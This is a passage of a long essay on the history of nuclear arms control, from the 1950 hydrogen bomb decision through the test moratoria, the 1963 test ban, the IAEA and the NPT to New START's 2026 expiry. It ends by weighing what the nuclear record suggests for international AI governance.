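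McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. Truman had already found a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff persuasive. The Chiefs argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not prevent this. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that took seven minutes, the committee of three brought Truman its recommendation to go ahead. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

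Truman reasonably asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, but knowing that they could did not settle whether the United States should. That decision also depended on how likely the Russians were to build it, how much the United States would lose by waiting to see, and whether it would find out in time.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, racing and simply abstaining, but considers those options much too crude. Nobody offered him what Bundy calls a thermonuclear test ban, which was essentially the Fermi and Rabi plan. Each side would promise not to set off a large fusion explosion, but theoretical work could continue. The United States would watch for violations with the aircraft and instruments that had detected the Soviet atomic test. Because nobody would have to enter Soviet territory, the ban would have avoided the Soviet objection to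 inspectors, which had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

The plan got so little attention for several reasons. The committee had agreed to keep its advice secret, and nobody seems to have asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate. George Kennan, who was advising Acheson on the issue, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he could not judge whether they were enough to make waiting safe. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate could force his hand. Bundy suspects that Oppenheimer was so disgusted by the lobbying for the Super that he stopped looking for a compromise. On 21 October Oppenheimer still thought exploring the weapon was unavoidable, but less than ten days later he opposed any development.

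A test ban would have needed careful drafting, because either side could have disputed which tests it covered. The United States was planning to test boosting, which also involves fusion, and the Soviet Union was working on a large bomb that got part of its power from fusion. Bundy admits Stalin might well have refused, and mainly regrets that nobody asked him.

### York's estimate of the cost of waiting

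Herbert York, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California during the 1950s, asked in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and Stalin had ignored it. He started from the record of tests.

| Date | Test | Type | Yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | First full hydrogen bomb design, far too heavy to use as a weapon | 10 |
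| November 1952 | King (US) | Fission only | 0.5 |
| 12 August 1953 | "Joe 4" (Soviet) | Partly fusion; could not be scaled up to many megatons | 0.4 |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | Hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft | 15 |
| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 (Soviet) | First full Soviet hydrogen bomb design | 1.6 |

The Soviet Union tested a weapon comparable to Mike three years after the American test. People who thought the United States had started just in time counted nine months, from Mike to the Soviet test Joe 4. But Joe 4 was probably less powerful than King, an American bomb that contained no fusion fuel.

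In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests its hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States, which has only been improving its fission bombs, detects Joe 4 in August 1953, realises that it is partly a fusion device and starts a crash programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test. York thinks a later programme would have been at least as fast, because it would have had better computers and the results of the boosting tests. In this case, the United States tests its own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956, at about the same time as the Soviet Union.

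He thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would have needed until 1957 or 1958. Soviet scientists learned from Mike that a much better design than theirs existed, and the test's fallout may have given them clues about that design. Mike certainly got their leaders' attention. Shortly afterwards Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, wrote to its scientific head that the Americans seemed to have tested something like the device that became Joe 4, and that Soviet scientists must make every effort to finish theirs. If the United States had not tested Mike, it might have waited and still built the weapon first. In that case *s* could even be slightly above 2, since neither country would have had hydrogen bombs for several more years.

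York's weakest assumption is that American designers would have found the key idea as quickly as they actually did. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of a workable design in early 1951, during the final calculations for a fusion experiment that was part of the response to the Soviet bomb. Without that experiment they might have taken longer. But York's argument doesn't depend on exact dates, because it takes years to go from one successful test to a useful number of weapons, and in 1955 the American arsenal was still about twelve times the size of the Soviet one. A Soviet lead of a year would have been alarming, but it is hard to see how Stalin's successors could have used it to win a war.

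Bundy accepts this on technical grounds but thinks it fails politically. A president who had given up the hydrogen bomb and then had to announce that the Soviet Union had one would have been in terrible trouble. This is a fair objection, but it concerns a different *s*, since one-sided restraint might have harmed Truman a great deal even if it harmed the country very little.

### Sakharov on what Stalin would have done

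Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria understood what the weapon could do and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. They would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed on either way. In the model, Stalin was a ruler for whom arming alone was worth 5.

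The timing supports him. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, Sakharov's teacher Igor Tamm was officially assigned in June 1948 to study a hydrogen bomb, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. The institute's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* notes that Soviet leaders, unlike American ones, did not need persuading. Sakharov also had no wish to excuse the Soviet Union's opponents or flatter its government. He described his position in those years as practically a mirror image of Teller's, and he later became the best-known Soviet dissident. In *Sakharov's turning point* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces part of this change to the November 1955 test, which Sakharov watched in Kazakhstan.

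Still, Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 with no access to Stalin's deliberations, and he was writing about them decades later. His judgement is also specific to Stalin, who died in March 1953. York thought it possible, though with a chance well under one half, that Eisenhower and Khrushchev could have dealt with the hydrogen bomb if it had still been unbuilt when they were in charge, because both were more interested in limiting arms.

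York and Sakharov can both be right, although people often cite them against each other, because York is mostly estimating *s* and Sakharov is estimating *p*. If Sakharov is right that *p* was near zero, the United States would have lost 2 − *s* by holding back, and if York is right, that was close to nothing. The best case for the Fermi and Rabi plan is therefore that the United States would have lost little by trying it. Stalin would probably have refused or cheated, but the United States would have found out when he tested, and it would then have started its own programme with a better justification.

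### The proposal to postpone the first test

Vannevar Bush tried to revive the idea in 1952. By then he and Oppenheimer were on a panel advising the State Department on disarmament, with Bundy as its secretary. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. He presented the offer as a test of Soviet sincerity, because the Americans could learn without inspections whether the Soviets kept their word.

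The panel then proposed postponing Mike. The test was due on 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election, so the outgoing government would make a choice its successor could not undo. After a successful test, a promise not to develop the hydrogen bomb would be worth much less, and the Soviet Union would know that such a bomb could be built.

The United States would have risked less by waiting than in 1949, because American designers now had a workable design and could have tested it within months of a Soviet violation. But the device was almost ready, many people wanted it tested, and American soldiers were fighting Soviet-backed armies in Korea. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. Bush took his case as high as Acheson, who would not try to change the plan. When officials discussed a delay that October, the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, told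 them to put the idea out of their minds and destroy any papers about it.

Stalin died four months after the Mike test. If the panel had got a postponement of even six months, the United States could have made its offer to his successors. Nobody in 1952 could have planned on this, but it is an argument for delaying irreversible steps when waiting would do little harm.

### How the testing halt of 1958 began

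By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and public fear of fallout had made testing unpopular. Governments began to talk about halting tests, not always sincerely. In October 1954 a British diplomat suggested that the Americans propose a halt to the Soviet Union, arguing that there was no risk the Soviets would accept and that the offer would be good propaganda.

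The Soviet Union announced its own halt on 31 March 1958. It had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to start one, so the Soviet Union gave up little by stopping, but the Americans would have given up a lot if they had joined. American officials dismissed the halt as propaganda. A gesture of restraint that sacrifices nothing is safe to make, but it gives the other side little evidence of a government's intentions, because a government that did not intend to stop could make it too.

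The United States carried out its tests that summer, while scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect violations of a ban. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations if the Soviet Union did the same. He would extend the halt a year at a time if the negotiators made progress on inspection and broader disarmament. Britain made a similar offer but disliked tying a test ban to disarmament. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the British pressing Washington to drop the link. Washington did so in January 1959.

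Everyone hurried to test before the talks opened on 31 October. The United States set off 37 explosions, some of them tiny, in seven weeks in Nevada. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September, saying that the others had ignored its example, and set off two more bombs on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold back for the time being. This small act of restraint probably saved the halt, because the United States could easily have justified a test in reply.

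### Who kept it

None of the three governments is known to have tested a weapon for the next 34 months, though they signed no agreement. American scientists at Los Alamos conducted a few dozen safety experiments in which fission released less energy than a few pounds of explosive. Eisenhower approved these and did not count them as tests. They show how hard it is to define exactly what a halt forbids, but they would not have produced new weapons.

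The promises behind the halt weakened as the negotiations dragged on, mainly because American scientists found that small underground explosions were harder to detect than they had thought. In August 1959 the Soviet Union said that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the American moratorium would expire at the end of the year. The United States would then consider itself free to test, but would announce any resumption in advance.

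The halt nevertheless continued for another twenty months. Each government risked little by waiting, because it could detect any sizeable atmospheric test by the others and respond. None wanted the blame for resuming tests first.

France had not promised to stop testing, and it carried out four tests in the Algerian Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961. The Soviet Union complained that France was a member of NATO and could be testing on behalf of the others. This was not very plausible, since the Americans were refusing to share designs with France and would have learned almost nothing from French fission bombs. But France did show that a halt among the leading powers gives a latecomer no reason to stop, because a latecomer has the most to learn from its first few tests.

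### The Soviet resumption

Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume. Sakharov passed him a note saying that new tests would mainly help the United States, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of everyone at dinner. Sakharov also objected on moral grounds. He had estimated that fallout would eventually kill about 10,000 people for every megaton exploded in the atmosphere. He published a paper on this in 1958, and the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* says he regarded the paper as the start of his growing social awareness.

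The Soviet government announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb two days later. It carried out more than fifty tests in just over two months, including one of about 50 megatons on 30 October, the largest man-made explosion ever. A series like that needs planning, so the preparations must have been under way while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva.

It is debatable whether this broke a promise. The Soviet pledge of 1959 depended on what the Western powers did, and France, a Western power, had since tested. The United States had also declared itself free to test twenty months before the Soviet Union resumed. But France had no earlier halt to break, and if its tests were the real reason, the Soviet Union took a long time to react to them. More likely reasons are the crisis over Berlin, where the wall had gone up in August, and Soviet weakness in long-range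 missiles. A state that knows it is behind has more to gain from tests than one that is ahead, and Khrushchev, who had been bluffing about his missiles, may have wanted large explosions to keep the bluff going.

American opinion had begun to turn before the Soviet announcement. In late 1959 about three quarters of Americans told Gallup they wanted the halt to continue, but by July 1961 they favoured resuming tests by about two to one. The Soviet series then persuaded the holdouts, including Kennedy. On 3 September he and Harold Macmillan offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests that required no inspection, but the Soviet Union tested again, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered underground tests. He told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, that the Soviets had spat in America's eye three times and he could not just sit there. Opinion abroad was milder. The leaders of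 25 non-aligned countries, who opened a conference in Belgrade on the day of the first Soviet test, hardly criticised it, which disappointed those who expected world opinion to punish the first side to resume testing.

The United States set off its first underground test on 15 September, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The delay probably did not endanger the country, which had a far larger arsenal throughout, but the political damage was greater. In March 1962 Kennedy said that secret preparations during negotiations had taught the United States never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. After that, anyone who proposed an informal halt had to explain why it would not fail as the last one had.

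### Kennedy's speech and Osgood's small steps

Fifteen months later Kennedy did offer an uninspected halt, though a narrower one. At American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, he asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union and acknowledged how much it had suffered in the Second World War. He announced new talks in Moscow on a test ban. He also said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. The pledge left out underground tests, so each side could check it from outside the other's borders.

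The Soviet Union responded quickly. Its newspapers printed the full speech, and the government stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. In early July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, and a treaty followed in August.

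This looks a lot like a strategy that the psychologist Charles Osgood had described a year earlier in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. Osgood thought that two frightened rivals could get stuck because each demanded proof of good faith before it would move. One of them should therefore start by itself, under certain rules:

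- The first steps should be too small to weaken its ability to retaliate.
- It should announce each step in advance, explain that the purpose is to reduce tension, and then carry the step out on schedule.
- It should invite the rival to respond in some way of its own choosing, without making the first steps depend on a promise.
- The rival should be able to see for itself that the step has happened.
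- It should continue for a while even without a reply, take larger steps if the rival responds, and resist firmly if the rival tries to take advantage.

In the model, a small step keeps *s* close to 2. If *s* is 1.9, the state needs only a slightly better than one in eleven chance that its rival will reciprocate. Taking several steps also lets the state learn about *p*, which it could otherwise only guess. The first step may give up too little to prove anything, as the Soviet halt of 1958 did, but ten kept promises in a row give a rival better evidence than one.

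The sociologist Amitai Etzioni read the events of 1963 this way in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He noted that the two sides kept trading small concessions into the autumn, such as an American sale of wheat and a joint declaration against putting nuclear weapons into orbit. Psychologists have since tested Osgood's rules in laboratory games. Svenn Lindskold reviewed these experiments in 1978 and found that players usually cooperated more after an opponent announced conciliatory moves and then carried them out. But the players were mostly students who had little at stake and did not answer to military leaders.

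Etzioni gives the speech too much credit for starting the process. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier, and they had been writing to each other about a test ban since December. Khrushchev had already agreed to the Moscow talks that Kennedy announced in the speech. He was also quarrelling with China and had his own reasons to want calmer relations with the West. There is little sign that Kennedy was deliberately following Osgood. He did not wait for other states to promise anything before halting tests, but the halt was conditional on what they did.

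The halt also required little sacrifice. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests at the end of 1962, and the United States had planned no more before 1964. It could still test underground, and did. Neither side gave up any warheads in these exchanges.

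## Limits that both sides accepted: the test ban and non-proliferation

The test ban that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963 is still in force, and none of them has tested in the atmosphere, under water or in space since. They trusted each other little more than in 1946, but the ban was much more limited than what they had tried to negotiate then. Each could check compliance from outside the others' territory and continue developing weapons through underground tests.

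### Fear of fallout

Public pressure for a ban came mostly from fear of fallout. The Atomic Heritage Foundation lists concern about health and the environment as a cause of the treaty, alongside a shared wish to restrain the arms race. Strontium-90, a fission product, behaves chemically like calcium. It settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and lodged in children's bones. Scientists in St. Louis collected baby teeth from local families and reported in 1961 that the teeth of children born in 1954 contained more strontium-90 than those of children born a few years earlier. That November, tens of thousands of American women went on strike for a day to demand an end to testing.

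This fear gave people a reason to object to atmospheric tests but not to underground ones, because an underground explosion that stays sealed doesn't contaminate milk. A ban on atmospheric tests would therefore meet most of the public's demand, even if the weapons laboratories kept testing underground.

### The experts' meeting of 1958

Before negotiating a ban, the two sides asked scientists whether anyone could detect violations. Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They found that instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away by their sound waves, radio pulses and radioactive debris. An underground test might produce only seismic waves, which look much like those from an earthquake.

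The experts hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes by the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every seismic station first moves away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves away from the source at some stations and towards it at others. But if the signal is weak, background noise hides the first movement. The experts proposed about 170 stations on land and ten on ships, and thought these could identify most explosions of five kilotons or more. Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would still look suspicious, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

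Much of this rested on a single underground test in Nevada. When the United States set off more that October, the signals were weaker than the experts had expected, and American officials told the Soviet delegates in January 1959 that the network would work well only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by a factor of about 300 by setting it off in a huge cavity. (A small American test in 1966 achieved a factor of about 70.) Soviet officials suspected the Americans of inventing difficulties to escape a ban. The difficulties were real, although some American scientists did oppose a ban and looked hard for ways a country could cheat.

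### Three inspections or seven

The two governments spent the next few years arguing over how many suspicious sites inspectors could visit each year. The figures for 1960 and early 1963 come from Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | Soviet Union would accept | United States wanted |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 3 a year | 20 a year |
| November 1961 | None | 12 to 20 a year |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 a year | 8 to 10 a year |
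| February 1963 | 2 or 3 a year | 7 a year |
| April 1963 | 2 or 3 a year, perhaps none | About 30 over seven years |

The last American offer comes from a press report of the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

The Soviet Union withdrew its offer of inspections in 1961, saying that the West wanted them only as a way to send in spies. Khrushchev renewed the offer in a letter of 19 December 1962, which the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes as seizing the initiative. He believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet one that two to four inspections would be enough, but the American said he had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three and the Americans had then made him look foolish. The Americans had some reason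 to expect him to go higher, because the Soviet Union had already proposed three between 1959 and 1961, as the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* notes.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The evidence supports him. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within Kennedy's administration over how many inspections it needed, and Kennedy also had to consider what the Senate would approve.

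Experts could not settle how many inspections were enough, because the answer depended on what a government wanted inspections to achieve. Suppose the stations record 100 suspicious tremors in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. With three inspections, they would have a 27 percent chance of visiting at least one test site, and with seven, a 53 percent chance. Real inspectors would choose better than that, but they might also reach the right place and find nothing. A government that wanted certainty needed far more than seven inspections, while one that only wanted to make cheating risky might have managed with three.

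Daley uses the dispute to warn people designing checks on AI training that more access gives more assurance but also exposes more secrets. The Soviet Union had unusually strong reasons to worry about exposure, since it was using secrecy to hide how few long-range missiles it had.

### A ban that outsiders could check

Khrushchev accepted a narrower ban in July 1963, which ended the argument over inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, and the negotiators in Moscow finished in 12 days. The United States already had aircraft that collected debris and instruments that could detect distant explosions. In October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect, it launched its first satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions in space.

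Neither side had much to gain from cheating, because it could learn most of what it wanted from legal underground tests. Either side could leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Each side therefore had to trust the other only for the time it took to detect a secret atmospheric test, usually a few days.

The treaty still needed the Senate's approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States ran a vigorous underground testing programme, kept its weapons laboratories strong, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its detection. Kennedy agreed. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

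The table shows how many tests the three countries carried out. Published counts differ by a few.

| | Tests to the end of 1963 | Of these, above ground, under water or in space | Tests from 1964 on, all underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 215 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 219 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Total | 591 | 455 | 1,199 |

The three countries thus carried out about twice as many tests after the ban as before it, though over nearly thirty years instead of eighteen. EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased. The treaty was very successful at reducing fallout but did very little to prevent new weapons, since the laboratories went on to develop smaller warheads and missiles that carried several each. It may have made a full ban harder to get, because fewer people campaigned against tests that no longer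 threatened their children.

France and China did not sign, and together they carried out nearly 70 more atmospheric tests, the last by China in 1980. American officials had hoped the ban would hinder China, which was a year away from its first bomb. During the Moscow talks Kennedy had his negotiator ask whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

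The signatories also tolerated small violations. The treaty forbids underground tests that spread debris beyond a country's borders, but both superpowers sometimes conducted tests that did so by accident. They asked each other for explanations and took no further action. Neither wanted to use these leaks as a reason to abandon the treaty, though a stricter government could have.

*The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963* credits the treaty with setting a precedent for later agreements, including a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In 1996 governments agreed on a ban on all tests, monitored by a worldwide network of stations, but it has not taken effect because not all the required countries have ratified it.

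### The International Atomic Energy Agency

A ban on tests in the atmosphere did not stop anyone from making fissile material. Preventing that was partly the job of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in Vienna in 1957. Eisenhower had proposed such a body in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He wanted governments to donate uranium to an international bank for peaceful use, which would leave less for bombs. The bank never became important, and the agency instead promoted nuclear power and inspected the plants that governments placed under its supervision.

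*You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* calls the agency much weaker than the authority that was first proposed. Governments accepted the agency because it owned no mines or enrichment plants and could not enter a country uninvited.

The agency's inspections are called safeguards, and they work much like an audit. A plant reports how much fissile material it held at the start of a period, how much arrived, how much left and how much remains. Inspectors check the figures by weighing and sampling the material, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. If the figures don't add up, someone may have taken some of the material.

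This works better at a reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel rods, than at a plant that dissolves them. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within one percent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the agency assumes a country needs only about 8 for its first bomb.

It is debatable whether Atoms for Peace did more good than harm. Roberts (2019), in *AI for Peace*, argues that it made the world safer by paving the way for inspections and later for the non-proliferation treaty. But Carl Robichaud, a nuclear security grantmaker, says in his Asterisk essay *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that nuclear trade under the programme also sped up the spread of plants that could make bomb material. India took the plutonium for its 1974 explosion from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The benefits Roberts describes came later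 and depended on a treaty that nobody could count on in 1953.

### The bargain of 1968

In the early 1960s few experts expected the spread of the bomb to stop. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told Kennedy that eight more states might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them by then, though India and South Africa got them later.

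Ireland began pressing for a non-proliferation treaty at the United Nations in 1958. The main obstacle was an American plan for a fleet of ships with nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries. Soviet officials feared that the fleet would bring West Germany closer to having its own nuclear weapons. The United States gave up the plan in 1966, and the American and Soviet governments then agreed fairly quickly on what the treaty would forbid.

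Under the non-proliferation treaty, a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear power and may keep its weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material. In return, the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament "in good faith", but the treaty sets no deadline and does not require them to accept any inspections.

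West Germany and other industrial countries complained that inspectors might steal commercial secrets and that American and British companies would escape this risk. The United States and Britain responded by volunteering their own civilian plants for inspection. Under the treaty, inspectors were also to concentrate on key points in a plant rather than roam freely. Governments settled this inspection dispute in 1968, but it concerned civilian plants, and the countries with the most to hide had exempted themselves.

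India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it thought the terms discriminated against states without the bomb. Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil also stayed out, as did France and China until 1992. Several of these countries had weapons programmes or were considering one, so the treaty at first had the least effect on the countries of greatest concern. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence.

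Governments strengthened the non-proliferation system mainly after alarming events. India's nuclear explosion led exporting countries to agree on which nuclear goods should require safeguards. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had been a member in good standing. The agency had been checking the sites that Iraq declared, but Iraq had not declared the rest. The agency then wrote stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, which give inspectors more information and access. According to Asterisk, about 140 states have accepted it.

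### Mutual vulnerability and the other explanations

*Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, offers an explanation for why the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded and the American Baruch Plan of 1946 failed. As Hatz summarises it, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could each devastate the other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had seen the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in an American lead. The study concludes that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

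This reasoning is plausible because a government that still hopes to win an arms race has little reason to freeze it, while two governments that can destroy each other both want to keep a third from drawing them into a war. Freezing the number of nuclear powers in 1968 also left the Soviet Union among them.

But "only" is too strong. The United States tried to keep the bomb from others in 1946, when nobody could threaten it with one. The Soviet Union stopped helping China build a bomb in 1959, when it could barely reach American cities. Vulnerability also grew gradually, so it does not explain very well why the treaty came in 1968 rather than five years earlier. China's test of 1964 and the end of the NATO fleet fit the timing better. Mutual vulnerability probably made the superpowers better partners, but they had other reasons to want the same treaty.

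The theory also does little to explain why more than a hundred other countries agreed to go without nuclear weapons. For some, an ally's protection was decisive. In the early 1970s South Korea began a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew a third of its troops from the country. American officials found out and threatened the alliance and South Korea's loans for nuclear power. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The treaty's moral force seems to have mattered much less than the fear of losing American protection.

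Sweden is better evidence that norms matter. It had no formal ally and could have built a bomb, but it gave up the idea during the 1960s after a long public debate in which many Swedes, including much of the governing party, opposed the weapon. Money was also a factor, and some Swedish officers expected American help in a war even without an alliance. Asterisk suggests that a norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than guarantees, export controls or pressure. It cites agreements such as the Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone and let neighbours reassure each other that none of them was secretly developing nuclear weapons.

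The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to test because countries that never wanted the bomb were the most likely to sign. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to allow for this statistically and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. That suggests the treaty had an effect, but it doesn't show whether the treaty worked through shame, inspections or the threat of sanctions. Security guarantees probably mattered most in the hardest cases, which were countries with a dangerous neighbour. Most other countries had less to gain from a bomb, so a norm did not have to be very strong to restrain them.

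### The hotline and the sharing of safety ideas

The superpowers also cooperated on confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting forces. One was the hotline of 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy, and both sides had resorted to public broadcasts to save time. The hotline linked teleprinters by cable, with a radio circuit as backup. The leaders wrote in their own languages instead of speaking, which gave translators time to work.

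The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going to help. Soviet leaders did not have to believe everything he wrote, because they could compare the message with what the aircraft did, and receiving it put them at no disadvantage.

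More surprisingly, the United States also shared ideas about weapon safety with the Soviet Union. In 1962 Kennedy ordered new locks, called permissive action links, that would keep American nuclear weapons in Europe from arming until someone entered a code. In December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them, because a rogue Soviet officer with a usable bomb would endanger Americans too. It is unclear how much the speech influenced the locks that the Soviet Union later used.

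In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines such cases of American help to the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, he finds that success depends on how complex the technology is and how far the two sides trust each other. The idea of a coded lock can be explained in one speech without revealing much about the warhead. Fitting an advanced lock inside a particular warhead takes long technical cooperation, during which each side may expose its designs.

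Later events fit this pattern. In the 1990s, American and Russian laboratories worked together for years on guarding nuclear material and visited each other's sites. A smaller exchange with Chinese laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. Countries that don't trust each other can therefore cooperate in limited ways. This works when one side can help the other by sharing an idea and an accident would hurt both.

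### Where the limits stand in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year, more than twice the number Kennedy had asked for in February 1963. But the treaty had weakened well before it expired, because inspections stopped in 2020 due to the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

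Perry World House (2026) blames the failure to extend New START mainly on Russia's war in Ukraine and on American worries that the US arsenal was too small to deal with China's build-up as well as Russia. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, a proposal the Quincy Institute discusses in a January 2026 brief. China was never a party to the treaty. A limit that satisfies two countries may look too low to one of them if it must also deter a third, and nobody has found limits that would satisfy all three.

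The non-proliferation treaty remains in force, and its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. Its review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, as the previous two had, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House says that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make Iran negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far.

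A failed conference doesn't change any country's obligations. A more serious strain, which the Belfer Center mentions, is that American allies face growing threats in their regions and are less sure of American protection. South Korea started its nuclear weapons programme in much the same situation in the 1970s, and the United States stopped it by threatening to end an alliance that South Korea still thought worth keeping.

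## How far the comparison between nuclear technology and AI holds

People who want international rules for AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed an equivalent for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also held up the agency as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Critics reply that AI is too different from nuclear technology. A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval carried in Russian, adds that nuclear governance worked less well than its admirers think.

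### What Hatz found

Hatz examined how scholars use the comparison. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", then checked their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 works by the problem they address.

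| Problem area | What writers draw on |
|---|---|
| Early development of a new technology | Szilard's secrecy campaign, Soviet spying, the plans of 1946 |
| International security and strategy | Arms races, deterrence, control of scarce inputs |
| International institutions and agreements | The inspection agency, arms treaties, verification |
| Domestic safety regulation | Oversight of nuclear power, liability for accidents, incident reports |

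The nuclear lessons easiest to apply to AI may come from domestic regulation of nuclear power rather than from the bomb, because power regulators already deal with private companies. One proposal would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must. AI developers would find this harder, because engineers can calculate what a reactor will do if its cooling fails much better than anyone can predict what a new AI model will do.

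Hatz's main finding is that much of this work doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some scholars borrow concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the security dilemma with features of patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Others use nuclear history as a warning, as Ord does with Soviet spying. Although the Baruch Plan failed, it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control for emerging technologies.

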